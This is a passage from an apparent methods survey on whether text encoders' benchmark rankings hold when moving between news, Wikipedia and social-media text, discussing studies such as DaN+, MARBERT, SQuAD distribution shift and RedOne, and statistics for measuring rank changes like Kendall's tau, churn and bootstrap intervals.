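To isolate domain, researchers need one task, one labelling guide and several sources of text, preferably with the same annotators throughout. OntoNotes, an English dataset with named entity labels, covers newswire, broadcasts, magazines, telephone conversations and web text, but it has no tweets. Plank, Jensen and van der Goot (2021) came closer to this for Danish in *DaN+*. They applied one named entity guide to news, Reddit, Twitter and Arto, a defunct Danish social network, and a native speaker annotated the whole dataset.

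They then fine-tuned two encoders on labelled German and Danish text that included no social media, and measured F1 on all four Danish sources. Multilingual BERT's Danish pre-training text came only from Wikipedia, while Danish BERT's also included web pages, debate forums and film subtitles.

| Encoder | News | Reddit | Twitter | Arto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 80.7 | 58.0 | 60.9 | 54.9 |
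| Danish BERT | 80.1 | 51.0 | 62.9 | 55.5 |

The two encoders swap places between news and Twitter, and Plank and colleagues attribute Danish BERT's lead on Arto to the forum text in its training data. But the margins on news and Arto are only 0.6 points, and the Arto test set has 115 labelled names. On Reddit, which is also social media, the multilingual encoder trained on Wikipedia leads by 7 points, probably because it handles English better and the Reddit posts contain 842 English words, about 9% of the total. With the task and labels held constant, the reversal is small and depends on the platform.

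Several differences besides domain remained in this design. Test items average 18 tokens in the news set and 46 in the Twitter set. The Reddit posts all date from one day in November 2019, and Plank and colleagues chose tweets that contained emotion words and at least three words missing from a dictionary. Danish BERT was also trained only on lower-case text, which can make names harder to find regardless of domain.

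### Arabic question answering

MARBERT led most of the Arabic tweet tasks but came last of six encoders on four question-answering tests. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues proposed that the cause was the length of the passages MARBERT saw in pre-training, although the result looks like a strong case of domain shift, since the tests draw largely on Wikipedia.

The encoder has to read the question and the passage together. The researchers fine-tuned every model on inputs of up to 384 tokens, but MARBERT and ARBERT were pre-trained on sequences of only 128. BERT-type encoders learn a separate vector for each position in the input, so pre-training on 128 tokens leaves the vectors for later positions untrained. It also does not train the model to connect words that are further apart.

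Abdul-Mageed and colleagues therefore continued MARBERT's pre-training with passages of 512 tokens and called the result MARBERT-v2. The table gives F1.

| Test | AraBERT | ARBERT | MARBERT | MARBERT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCD | 59.92 | 60.73 | 55.14 | 63.05 |
| AR-MLQA | 55.42 | 53.65 | 45.14 | 59.39 |
| AR-XQuAD | 68.79 | 67.90 | 58.46 | 72.48 |
| AR-TyDiQA | 64.39 | 66.94 | 57.51 | 67.67 |

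The new version of MARBERT gains 14 points on AR-XQuAD, but it differs from the original in more than passage length. It also made 40 more passes through additional formal text, which consisted of everything ARBERT had learned from plus another 8.6 GB of news. The researchers note that the original MARBERT had seen no Wikipedia, the source of some of the questions. Longer passages, formal text or more training could each account for the gain.

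ARBERT is a partial control for text length, because it was pre-trained on formal text but had the same 128-token limit as MARBERT. It scored 9.4 points above MARBERT on AR-XQuAD, about two thirds of MARBERT-v2's gain. On the other three tests the share ranges from 60% to 93%. ARBERT also stayed within 2 points of AraBERT on three of the four tests and beat it by 2.6 on the other, although AraBERT accepts 512 tokens. Short passages alone evidently did not prevent an encoder from doing well on this task, so formal text is the better explanation for most of the gain. The control is imperfect because ARBERT was also trained to judge whether one passage follows another, which may help a model match a question to a passage. MARBERT's training omitted this task because tweets are short.

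Two more training runs would settle the matter, one continuing MARBERT on the formal text at 128 tokens and the other continuing it on tweets joined into passages of 512 tokens. Question answering on tweets would also help. *SuperTweetEval* (Antypas, Ushio and colleagues, 2023) includes such a task, but the answer need not appear in the tweet, so a model has to write it. The paper reports no scores for RoBERTa or tweet encoders on this task.

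MARBERT's place in the overall Arabic ranking depends on how much weight question answering gets. The overall score is the average of eight results, one of them for question answering, and MARBERT comes fourth with 75.99, behind MARBERT-v2, XLM-R Large and ARBERT. On the other seven results, MARBERT averages 81.3, ahead of MARBERT-v2 (81.1), ARBERT (80.2) and XLM-R Large (80.2).

### Model size

Larger encoders usually score higher on every kind of text. Antypas and colleagues tested base and large versions of RoBERTa and of TimeLM, a family of encoders with RoBERTa's design and further training on tweets. The large versions have about 354 million parameters, nearly three times as many as the base versions. All ten tasks in the table use tweets, and a higher score is always better, although the measure varies by task.

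| Task | RoBERTa Base | TimeLM Base | RoBERTa Large | TimeLM Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in a word's meaning | 65.08 | 68.14 | 63.86 | 68.41 |
| Choosing among 100 emoji | 31.56 | 33.45 | 34.09 | 35.64 |
| Emotion | 55.27 | 55.61 | 57.95 | 58.53 |
| Hate speech | 71.09 | 79.38 | 82.32 | 82.54 |
| Intimacy | 52.44 | 68.95 | 22.28 | 58.53 |
| Named entities | 59.10 | 58.20 | 60.00 | 60.40 |
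| Which entity a name refers to | 83.19 | 83.95 | 84.92 | 85.30 |
| Sentiment | 50.75 | 51.89 | 54.50 | 54.65 |
| Similarity of two tweets | 74.42 | 72.24 | 68.15 | 74.64 |
| Topic | 45.34 | 36.65 | 58.71 | 58.84 |

TimeLM, which was trained on tweets, beats RoBERTa, a general encoder, on all ten tasks when both are Large and on seven when both are Base. But RoBERTa Large beats TimeLM Base on seven of the ten tasks, so someone who compared only those two would conclude that training on tweets does not help with tweets.

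Model size usually affects scores more than training on tweets does. Moving from RoBERTa Base to RoBERTa Large gains 2.1 points on the median task. Training on tweets gains 1.0 points at the base size and 0.5 at the large size, where six of TimeLM's ten leads are below 0.6. Some of the bigger differences seem to come from failed fine-tuning. For example, RoBERTa Large scored 22.28 on intimacy, 30 points below RoBERTa Base, and that dataset has only 1,191 training tweets.

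Model size also reduces MARBERT's lead. The much larger XLM-R Large beat it on four of 17 Arabic sentiment datasets. Two of the four consist of tweets, on which XLM-R Large scored 93.5 to MARBERT's 90.0 and 62.0 to its 60.4.

### Design and fine-tuning settings

Encoders of the same size can still differ in architecture and pre-training task. Warner and colleagues reported that ModernBERT outscored DeBERTaV3 on several benchmarks. But the two models were trained on different text, and Warner and colleagues gave few details of ModernBERT's, so its architecture might not be the reason it scored higher.

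Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) removed this uncertainty for French in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*. Two French encoders, one with RoBERTa's design and the other with DeBERTaV3's, had already been trained on the same 275 billion tokens, mostly web pages, with some academic papers and Wikipedia. Antoun and colleagues trained a ModernBERT on that collection with the DeBERTaV3 model's tokenizer, and a second ModernBERT on a larger, carefully filtered French collection to see what better data would add. They tuned the fine-tuning settings for each model and averaged the results of five runs.

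| Design and pre-training text | Names (F1) | Questions (F1) | Reviews | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, shared text | 91.99 | 80.39 | 95.07 | 92.00 | 81.75 |
| DeBERTaV3, shared text | 93.40 | 83.04 | 95.63 | 93.06 | 84.82 |
| ModernBERT, shared text | 92.03 | 81.34 | 95.18 | 92.79 | 83.28 |
| ModernBERT, filtered text | 91.80 | 81.11 | 95.04 | 92.55 | 83.66 |

DeBERTaV3 scored highest on all five tasks, 0.3 to 1.7 points above the ModernBERT trained on the same text. It made one pass through the collection, while ModernBERT made about three. Antoun and colleagues conclude that DeBERTaV3 learns more from the same amount of text and that ModernBERT's main advantage is speed. ModernBERT processed a trillion tokens in 1,300 hours of computing on a high-end chip, while DeBERTaV3 took 2,700 hours to process about a quarter as many.

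The filtered text raised or lowered ModernBERT's scores by less than 0.4 points. Antoun and colleagues write that it helped slightly on questions, reviews and inference, but in their table F1 on questions and accuracy on reviews went down. Both of their collections are mainly web text, so the small difference does not mean that replacing web pages with tweets would also make little difference. The design effect is more useful for comparing domains, because a gap of 0.3 to 1.7 points is as large as many of the differences between general and social media encoders. Design here includes the training objective, since DeBERTaV3 learns to spot words that another model has replaced and ModernBERT learns to fill in hidden ones.

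*U4RASD at KnowledgeGraphEval-2026*, a paper on extracting relations from Arabic text, reports scores of 92.69 for AraModernBERT, 92.20 to 92.29 for AraBERTv02-Large, 91.96 for ARBERTv2 and 88.33 for NeoAraBERT. These encoders differ in too many ways to attribute their ranking to a single cause without such controls.

Fine-tuning settings can change how encoders rank even on one dataset. Abdul-Mageed et al. and Inoue et al. both tested the same four encoders on ANERcorp, the Arabic news collection.

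| Encoder | Abdul-Mageed and colleagues | Inoue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 89.13 (1) | 82.8 (2) |
| mBERT | 86.78 (2) | 76.7 (4) |
| ARBERT | 84.38 (3) | 83.6 (1) |
| MARBERT | 80.64 (4) | 79.3 (3) |

Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0, although the task and the source of the text are the same. Inoue and colleagues trained for three epochs instead of 25, with a learning rate 25 times as high, and used four entity types instead of three. MARBERT trails AraBERT and ARBERT in both laboratories, so its weakness on news is probably real. ARBERT's poor performance on news is less certain, and half of the Arabic reversal between news and Twitter depends on it.

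### Date

Datasets also differ in age, and a model fine-tuned on old posts may not recognize the people and events in new ones. Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024) measured this in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, using five Twitter tasks and ten encoders, including RoBERTa, BERTweet and several versions of TimeLM.

They fine-tuned each encoder on older tweets and tested it on newer ones. For comparison, they split the newer tweets into four parts, mixed three with the older tweets, fine-tuned on a sample of the mixture and tested on the fourth. Both training sets were the same size, so the difference between the two scores is the performance lost by training only on older tweets.

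| Task | Period of the test tweets | Average loss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 4 to 14 March 2015 | 4.5 |
| Named entities | September 2020 to August 2021 | 2.4 |
| Which entity a name refers to | August to November 2021 | 1.7 |
| Topic | September 2020 to August 2021 | 0.8 |
| Sentiment | 2018 | −0.1 |

The tasks that depend on names and events lost the most performance. The hate speech tweets cover only eleven days, and many concern contestants on *My Kitchen Rules*, a television cooking contest. The two training sets also had different shares of hateful tweets. When Ushio and Camacho-Collados equalized these shares, the average benefit of training on tweets from the test period fell from 5.2% to 3.1%, so much of the apparent effect of time came from the mix of labels. Pre-training on newer tweets did not reliably prevent the losses.

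Ushio and Camacho-Collados do not say whether the order of the encoders changed, but their hate speech results suggest that it could have. The benefit of training on tweets from the test period ranged from 2.9% for BERTweet Large to 7.3% for RoBERTa Base, a difference that could reorder encoders with close scores. Date is therefore a particular concern when comparing named entity recognition on news and tweets, the task that gave the clearest Arabic reversal.

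Later work examines the causes of such losses more closely. *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts* (2025) describes a classifier that adapts to shifts between periods by routing texts through different parts of the model. *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (2026) reports that changes over time have several distinct sources, and warns that treating them as one can hide their separate effects. *Drift Happens* (2026) compares types of model by training them on all data up to a given date and testing them on earlier and later periods. Its datasets are yearbook photographs, Amazon reviews and scientific papers, but applying the same method to several tweet encoders would show whether their ranking changes over time.

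### What to hold constant

Before attributing a reversal to domain, a researcher should check the following:

- The task, the score and the list of labels are the same in both domains, and annotators followed one guide.
- The texts have similar lengths, or the researcher has cut the longer ones to match. Every encoder's pre-training passages were at least as long as the test inputs.
- The fine-tuning sets have the same number of examples and a similar mix of labels.
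- The texts come from the same years, and the gap in time between training and test data is the same in both domains.
- The language variety is the same, or the researcher reports results for standard language and dialect separately.
- The encoders have about the same number of parameters, the same design and the same training exercise. The cleanest pair is one encoder before and after further pre-training on tweets, with an equal amount of extra formal text as a control.
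- Each encoder gets the same search for good fine-tuning settings and the same number of repeated runs in each domain.

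## Cases where the ranking survives a change of domain

The best evidence that a ranking can carry over from one domain to another comes from question answering. Researchers submit systems to the leaderboard for SQuAD, a test on Wikipedia passages, as programs that other people can rerun. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) ran more than 100 of these systems, without changing any settings, on new questions about Wikipedia articles, news, Reddit posts and product reviews. Systems that were far apart on Wikipedia nearly always kept their order on the other three kinds of text, but systems with close scores often did not.

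### The rebuilt SQuAD tests

Miller and colleagues built four new tests from passages in 48 new Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016 and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods. They matched the passages to SQuAD's in length and gave crowd workers almost the same instructions, interface and time as SQuAD's workers had. One worker wrote and answered up to five questions about a passage, and at least two others answered the same questions. Each test has between 7,938 and 10,065 questions. The tests differ mainly in the source of the text, so a change in ranking can't come from a different task or labelling guide.

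F1 in this task measures the word overlap between a system's answer and the correct one. If the correct answer is "Robert F. Kennedy" and a system answers "Kennedy", its precision is 100 and its recall 33.3, which gives an F1 of 50. The system's score is its average F1 over all questions.

The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500. The table compares their average score with the scores of five of the systems. XLNet is a general language model from 2019, XLNet-123 is a variant of it, and the two BiDAF systems use an older kind of neural network.

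| System | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | *New York Times* | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.1 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 84.4 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 82.7 | 72.6 | 69.2 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 59.6 | 56.2 |

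Average F1 across all the systems fell by 3.8 points on the *New York Times*, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. Human scores fell by about 3 points on Reddit and Amazon, but they fell by almost as much on the new Wikipedia questions, so the change of domain itself had almost no effect on people's scores. Miller and colleagues examined whether answer types, question grammar and the reasoning that the questions require could explain the systems' losses. Differences in answer type would account for only 2 to 3 of the 14 points lost on Reddit, and differences in grammar for 1.9.

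The losses were large but regular. For each new test, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts a system's new score from its old one:

new score = intercept + slope × old score

| New test | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| *New York Times* | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 1.36 | 0.89 |

R² is the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for, and 1 would mean a perfect prediction. A slope of 1.19 means that a one-point lead on Wikipedia becomes, on average, a 1.19-point lead on Reddit. Better systems therefore lost less. BERT-Large dropped 11.5 points on Reddit, compared with 17.6 for BiDAF.

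The SQuAD ranking changed little in other domains. On the *New York Times*, only eight of 104 systems moved by more than ten places. Eight of SQuAD's top ten stayed in the top ten on the *New York Times* and Reddit, and all ten did on Amazon.

First place was less stable. XLNet led on SQuAD but not on any of the three new domains. Delphi, fourth on SQuAD with 94.7, led on all three. Its developers had trained it on five question-answering datasets besides SQuAD. Varied training data may have helped, although many other systems trained this way gained little or nothing on the new domains.

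XLNet is the main exception to the linear pattern. It fell from first on SQuAD to 34th on the *New York Times* and lost 10.7 F1 points, while XLNet-123, which had scored almost the same on SQuAD, lost 2.2. Its exact-match score, the percentage of answers that are correct word for word, fell by about 40 points. Because this drop was much larger than the drop in F1, XLNet probably found roughly the right words but often started or ended the answer in the wrong place. Miller and colleagues suspected unusual punctuation characters, but converting them to plain ones didn't remove the drop.

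### Why a close fit still lets leaders swap

These results are compatible with reversals such as MARBERT's, from first on tweets to last on Arabic news, for two reasons. First, nearly all the systems had learned the task from the same Wikipedia questions, and the list includes no encoder made for social media, as MARBERT was. Without such a specialist, general quality decides most of the order. Second, the systems' scores were further apart. They ranged from 54.7 to 95.1 on SQuAD, about 40 points, whereas the six encoders on the Arabic news collection ANERcorp were all within 10 points of each other.

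An illustration with assumed numbers shows how much the range matters. Suppose that scores on Reddit follow a line with a slope of 1.19, and that each system misses the line by a random amount, its residual, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two residuals then has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or 2.83 points. If the residuals are independent and follow a normal distribution, the chance that two systems change places is

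chance of a swap = Φ(−1.19 × lead / 2.83)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value.

| Lead on Wikipedia | Expected lead on Reddit | Chance that the order reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 42% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 20% |
| 5 | 6.0 | 2% |
| 10 | 11.9 | about 1 in 80,000 |

A system with a half-point lead is only slightly more likely than not to keep that lead in the new domain, while a ten-point lead is safe. R² doesn't distinguish these cases, because it depends on how widely the systems' scores vary. If their Wikipedia scores have a standard deviation of 7 points, R² in this illustration is 0.95. If the standard deviation is 1 point, as it might be among the top systems, the same line and residuals give an R² of 0.26.

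Some SQuAD systems do swap ranks when the domain changes. InfoWord (base) scored 91.4 on SQuAD, against 91.3 for the original BERT Large, but was 2.2 points behind it on Reddit. The 95% confidence intervals of the two Reddit scores do not overlap.

### When scores in one domain predict scores in another

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with more than 350 models and 16 datasets, including the four that Miller and colleagues built. The models they fully fine-tuned on SQuAD followed a single trend regardless of architecture, and a model's size had little effect on how far it was from that trend.

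Models given only instructions, with or without a few examples, lay well above the trend. The best fully fine-tuned model led the best model given a few examples by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two averaged about the same on the other 15 datasets. According to the illustration above, a lead of that size should almost never disappear, so the calculation holds only for models that learned the task in the same way. The 15-dataset average could also hide individual datasets on which the order of the two models reversed.

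The same regularity appears in image recognition, with some exceptions. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared models' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images for ten pairs of datasets. With the accuracy scale stretched near 0% and 100%, a straight line fitted the results with an R² of at least 0.94 for nine of the ten pairs. Changing a model's settings, training time or number of training images moved it along that line.

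The pattern did not hold for slides of breast cancer tissue. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on slides from a new one. For photographs of wildlife, models pre-trained on other images followed a different line from models trained from scratch. The wildlife result is the closest parallel to text encoders with different pre-training text, since a ranking can reverse between two groups even if each group follows its own line closely.

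Models that do better in one domain can also do worse in another. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. The proof covers linear classifiers, which are much simpler than encoders. The same conditions may well arise in social media datasets, because many have subjective labels, such as sarcasm or hate speech.

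In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) removed the effect of general quality directly. They fine-tuned two families of generative models, OPT and OLMo2, on 32 to 128 examples of sentence inference and tested them repeatedly during training on seven other inference datasets. For each dataset, they predicted the model's score from its score in the training domain and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. They then checked whether these differences were correlated across datasets.

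Two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, with no consistent pattern. The study follows single models through training and does not rank encoders, but two of its models can be compared. After training on the same collection, the largest OPT model scored 89.0 in that domain and the largest OLMo2 model 87.4, a small gap given that OLMo2's score there varied by 12 points between runs. Yet OPT was 21 points ahead on SciTail, a test built from science questions, and 18 points behind on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words.

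Other work supports the narrower claim that rankings carry over better than scores. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) reports that changing the mix of test examples affected rankings less than absolute performance. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that error rates on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, do not transfer reliably to other tests, but models that score higher on it tend to score higher elsewhere too. Both findings concern the overall order, so they are not enough to choose between the top two models.

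*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) suggests a way to check without labels. It compares the line for accuracy with a line for agreement, which is how often two models give the same answer. Where the two lines match, a researcher could use agreement to estimate accuracy on unlabelled tweets.

### Small gains from specialized encoders

A ranking is also likely to survive if an encoder gains very little from specializing. Guo, Dong and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking of Transformer-Based Pre-Trained Models on Social Media Text Classification Datasets* (2020), using 25 datasets from Twitter, Facebook, Reddit and YouTube. They fine-tuned RoBERTa Base, BERTweet and ClinicalBioBERT, an encoder with further training on hospital notes, and reported the median accuracy of three runs. They recommended both RoBERTa and BERTweet for social media.

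BERTweet had the highest accuracy on 16 datasets, RoBERTa on seven and ClinicalBioBERT on two. BERTweet's average lead over RoBERTa was 1.0 point. If the two were equally good, BERTweet would beat RoBERTa on 16 or more of 25 datasets about 11% of the time, so the count is weak evidence that BERTweet is better. Significance tests on each dataset are more informative. The best model beat the runner-up significantly on five datasets, and BERTweet won on all five, by as much as 7.0 points on an aggressive-language dataset.

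BERTweet therefore seems to have a real but small advantage, which the study may understate. Some of the study's test sets have only 200 to 300 posts, too few to detect a gap of one or two points. Guo and colleagues also converted every post to lowercase and standardized hashtags and repeated letters, which removed some of the spelling that BERTweet learned from tweets. When BERTweet's developers corrected tweets with dictionaries, its scores also fell more than RoBERTa Base's.

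ClinicalBioBERT came last on all six health datasets of posts on subjects such as drug side effects. The style of the text evidently mattered more than its topic, at least for an encoder adapted on only about two million hospital records.

More recent work on medical and scientific text also finds that adaptive pretraining has small effects. Lynam and Henry (2026), in *Effects of Adaptive Pretraining in Specialized Domains for Named Entity Recognition*, compared nine language models on nine datasets of clinical, scientific and health-related social media text. They advise developers to use the adapted model closest to their task if one exists, and otherwise a general model, which is probably good enough. This advice can help developers decide whether to spend a limited budget on computing or on more labelled examples.

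*CardioLM* (2026) describes encoders for heart medicine in seven European languages. Continued pre-training made the models much better at predicting medical text in most of the languages, but it changed F1 on finding diseases, drugs, procedures and symptoms by at most 4 points in either direction. XLM-R Large, fine-tuned on all seven languages together, beat the best single-language model by up to 13 points. The experiment doesn't show whether its size or its additional labelled text mattered more.

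A 4-point effect is small compared with the 40-point range of the SQuAD systems. But it is as large as BERTweet's best lead over RoBERTa Base in its developers' tests, and it could reorder most of the encoders that a developer would seriously consider.

### Large generative models and encoders

Many developers now label posts by prompting a chatbot model without fine-tuning it. On hate speech, these models have caught up with general encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, matched and often beat them on five hate speech benchmarks. It is less clear whether chatbot models have also caught up with encoders made for tweets, because few studies compare the two directly.

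Chou and colleagues tested seven generative models on posts from Bluesky, a platform similar to Twitter. They gave each model the platform's own definition of a rude, intolerant or threatening post and asked for a yes or no. On rudeness, the models agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84% to 91% of posts. Pairs of human moderators agreed with each other on 83% to 92%, so the models scored about as high as these labels can measure. Three of the seven were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The study included no encoders, so it can't show whether one fine-tuned on Bluesky posts would have done as well with less computing.

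In a small direct comparison, a generative model outperformed two encoders, but only after fine-tuning. Mon Gomis, Fenollosa Arguedas and Lecumberri Arteta (2025), in *From BERT to Qwen*, fine-tuned all three on a collection of online hate speech, and the generative model, Qwen1.5 with 500 million parameters, came out slightly ahead. The encoders were DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and a RoBERTa further trained on 58 million tweets. Gemma 3, a generative model from Google with a billion parameters, did poorly without fine-tuning, but its F1 rose by 15 to 20 points when the prompt included eight labelled examples.

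The ranking of the three fine-tuned models is uncertain. Mon Gomis and colleagues report oversampling the rarer label before they split the data, so copies of the same post may have ended up in both training and validation, which would raise the score of a model that memorized posts. They also trained Qwen for three passes over the data and the encoders for two.

Fine-tuning on a community's own posts still helps generative models. Chou and colleagues describe a study of 15 Reddit communities in which researchers fine-tuned models of fewer than 15 billion parameters on comments that moderators had removed or kept. These models were on average 11.5% more accurate than larger models, including GPT-4o, that were given only instructions.

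Generative models, like encoders, can change rank between general and social media tests. In *RedOne*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5, a general model from Alibaba, and trained it further on a mixture of general text and social media posts, then on specific tasks from social platforms. The table compares their 7-billion-parameter version with the Qwen2.5 model it started from and with DeepSeek-V3, a much larger general model. Each figure is the average of a group of tests.

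| Model | General tests | Social media tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.22 | 61.90 |
| RedOne-7B | 63.83 | 66.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.01 | 52.86 |

RedOne is 11 points behind DeepSeek-V3 on general tests and 5 points ahead on social media, so a general model's size did not make up for its lack of training on posts, at least among models of 2025. But Zhao and colleagues trained RedOne on tasks that closely resemble the social media tests, including hashtag prediction and picking out the key words of a post. Much of the gain may come from practice at those tasks rather than familiarity with how people write online.

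The gain also varied by task. RedOne scored 74.7 on picking out key words, against 40.5 for DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek-V3 led on named entities by 56.0 to 51.9. BERTweet was also weaker on named entities than larger general encoders.

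## Measuring whether a ranking has changed

MARBERT ranks last on Arabic news but first on Arabic tweets, which looks like a clear change of ranking. To judge whether it is, a researcher needs to measure how much the two rankings disagree and estimate how much they would disagree by chance.

### Reversal rate, Kendall's tau and churn

The pairwise reversal rate is the share of model pairs whose order flips between two tests:

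reversal rate = reversed pairs / all pairs

Pairs with tied scores are left out. Kendall's tau puts the same count on a scale from 1 to −1:

tau = 1 − 2 × (reversed pairs / all pairs)

A tau of 0 means that half the pairs flip, which is the average result for two unrelated orders. Both measures give a swap at the bottom of the table as much weight as a swap at the top. Top-k churn covers only the best k models:

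churn = (k − number of models in both top-k lists) / k

Afolabi and Lee (2026), in *RankShift*, used all three to compare 16 programs that turn page images into text.

Six Arabic encoders form 15 pairs. On the news collection ANERcorp, their order from best to worst is XLM-R Large, AraBERT, XLM-R Base, mBERT, ARBERT, MARBERT. Their ranks on the Twitter set, in the same order, are 3, 5, 4, 6, 2, 1. A pair is reversed if the larger number comes before the smaller one. The 3 comes before two smaller numbers, the 5 before three, the 4 and the 6 before two each, and the 2 before one, so 10 of the 15 pairs are reversed. This gives a reversal rate of 67% and a tau of 1 − 20/15 = −0.33. Only XLM-R Large is in the top three on both sets, so the top-3 churn is 0.67.

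Listed in ANERcorp order, the models rank 1, 3, 5, 6, 2 and 4 on ACE 2003 newswire. Five of the 15 pairs are reversed, so tau is 0.33. One of the top three models is replaced, so the top-3 churn is also 0.33.

Tau is a coarse measure with only six models. Of the 720 possible orders, 169 reverse at least 10 of the 15 pairs in any given order, so two unrelated rankings would have a tau of −0.33 or lower 23% of the time.

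### Comparing news with news

A difference in encoder rankings between news and Twitter means little unless it is compared with the differences among news datasets. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues published scores for four news datasets and one Twitter dataset, which allow ten comparisons between datasets. ANERcorp and ACE 2003 newswire are both news, yet a third of the encoder pairs change order between them.

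| Datasets compared | Reversed pairs (of 15) | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| ANERcorp and ACE 2004 newswire | 3 | 0.60 |
| ANERcorp and ACE 2003 newswire | 5 | 0.33 |
| ANERcorp and ACE 2003 broadcast news | 8 | −0.07 |
| ACE 2004 newswire and ACE 2003 newswire | 6 | 0.20 |
| ACE 2004 newswire and ACE 2003 broadcast news | 9 | −0.20 |
| ACE 2003 newswire and ACE 2003 broadcast news | 5 | 0.33 |
| **Average, news with news** | **6** | **0.20** |
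| Twitter and ANERcorp | 10 | −0.33 |
| Twitter and ACE 2004 newswire | 9 | −0.20 |
| Twitter and ACE 2003 broadcast news | 8 | −0.07 |
| Twitter and ACE 2003 newswire | 5 | 0.33 |
| **Average, news with Twitter** | **8** | **−0.07** |

Going from one news set to another reverses six pairs of encoders on average, and going from news to Twitter reverses eight, so the change of domain accounts for only the extra two. The Twitter set agrees least with the other four datasets, but broadcast news agrees almost as little, with an average tau of 0.00. The Twitter set would also agree least one time in five by chance.

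XLM-R Base's training run on broadcast news apparently failed. Without that encoder, the average tau among the news sets rises to 0.37 and the average between news and Twitter falls to −0.15. Including it hides about half of the difference between these two averages. The benchmark also has only one Twitter set for this task, so it cannot be used to measure how much rankings differ between Twitter sets.

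*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of prediction from tables that contain text, offers a better baseline for studies with many datasets. Its 108 tables come from eight fields. For each field, the researchers computed tau between the ranking on that field's tables and the ranking on all 108, then did the same for 200 random sets with the same number of tables. Only the six food tables, with a tau of 0.27, fell below the range of the random sets. Education's tau of 0.54 was borderline, because the ranking on a small random set also differs from the full ranking.

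As a baseline, Afolabi and Lee kept the same file of correct answers and changed the method that matches a program's output to the correct text, which reversed the order of about 17% of program pairs. They then tested whether changing the format of that file reversed significantly more pairs. A rate of 26% was significantly above the baseline, but 20% was not. Their test overstates the evidence because it treats all 120 pairs as independent, although one program that falls from first to last reverses its order with every other program.

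### Where the noise comes from

Fine-tuning the same encoder twice on the same data gives two different scores. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) compares many runs of BERT that differed only in their random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the output layer (0.0006% of the model's parameters). Scores varied substantially, and on four GLUE tasks the best runs beat the published results for the same model and setup. When two encoders are compared, one therefore has an advantage if its score is the best of many runs and the other was trained only once.

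Scores still vary between training runs when one source of randomness is fixed. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) also examines a third source, dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training. On a small test of sentence inference, scores varied about as much with the starting values fixed as with the data order and dropout fixed.

Random seeds still affect the results of newer models. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, three runs of the best recipe scored 96.6, 96.9 and 95.7. Any two runs gave different answers on 2.7% of the test items.

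The test set adds noise of its own, because a different sample of posts would have given different scores. For two models of similar accuracy, the standard error of the gap between them, in points, is approximately

standard error = 100 × √(d / n)

where n is the number of test posts and d is the share of posts that exactly one of the two models gets right. With 1,000 posts and d at 10%, the standard error is 1 point, so a gap has to reach about 2 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Halving that threshold takes four times as many posts. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test of 899 questions for chatbot models, arrives at a similar limit: gaps under roughly 2 points could not be resolved.

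That benchmark also shows how stability can be overstated. The researchers drew random subsets of the questions and compared each subset's top-ten ranking with the ranking on all 899. Tau averaged 0.89 for half the questions and 0.97 for 90% of them. Because each subset is part of the full test, the two rankings share most of their noise. Comparing two halves with no questions in common would be stricter.

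Failed runs are the most damaging kind of noise because they do not average out. If four runs score 87 and one scores 54, the mean is 80.4 and the median is 87. The median better reflects what the encoder can do, and the number of failures is useful to anyone who plans to train it only once. Each Arabic encoder has only one published score per dataset, so readers cannot tell whether XLM-R Base would have scored higher with another seed.

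### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap estimates the noise from the test set by reusing the results that a researcher already has. For two encoders and one test set, it works as follows:

1. Draw as many posts as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some posts appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute both encoders' scores on that draw, and record the difference.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

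Both encoders have to be scored on the same sample. Otherwise, one could score higher because its sample contained easier posts, and the interval would be too wide.

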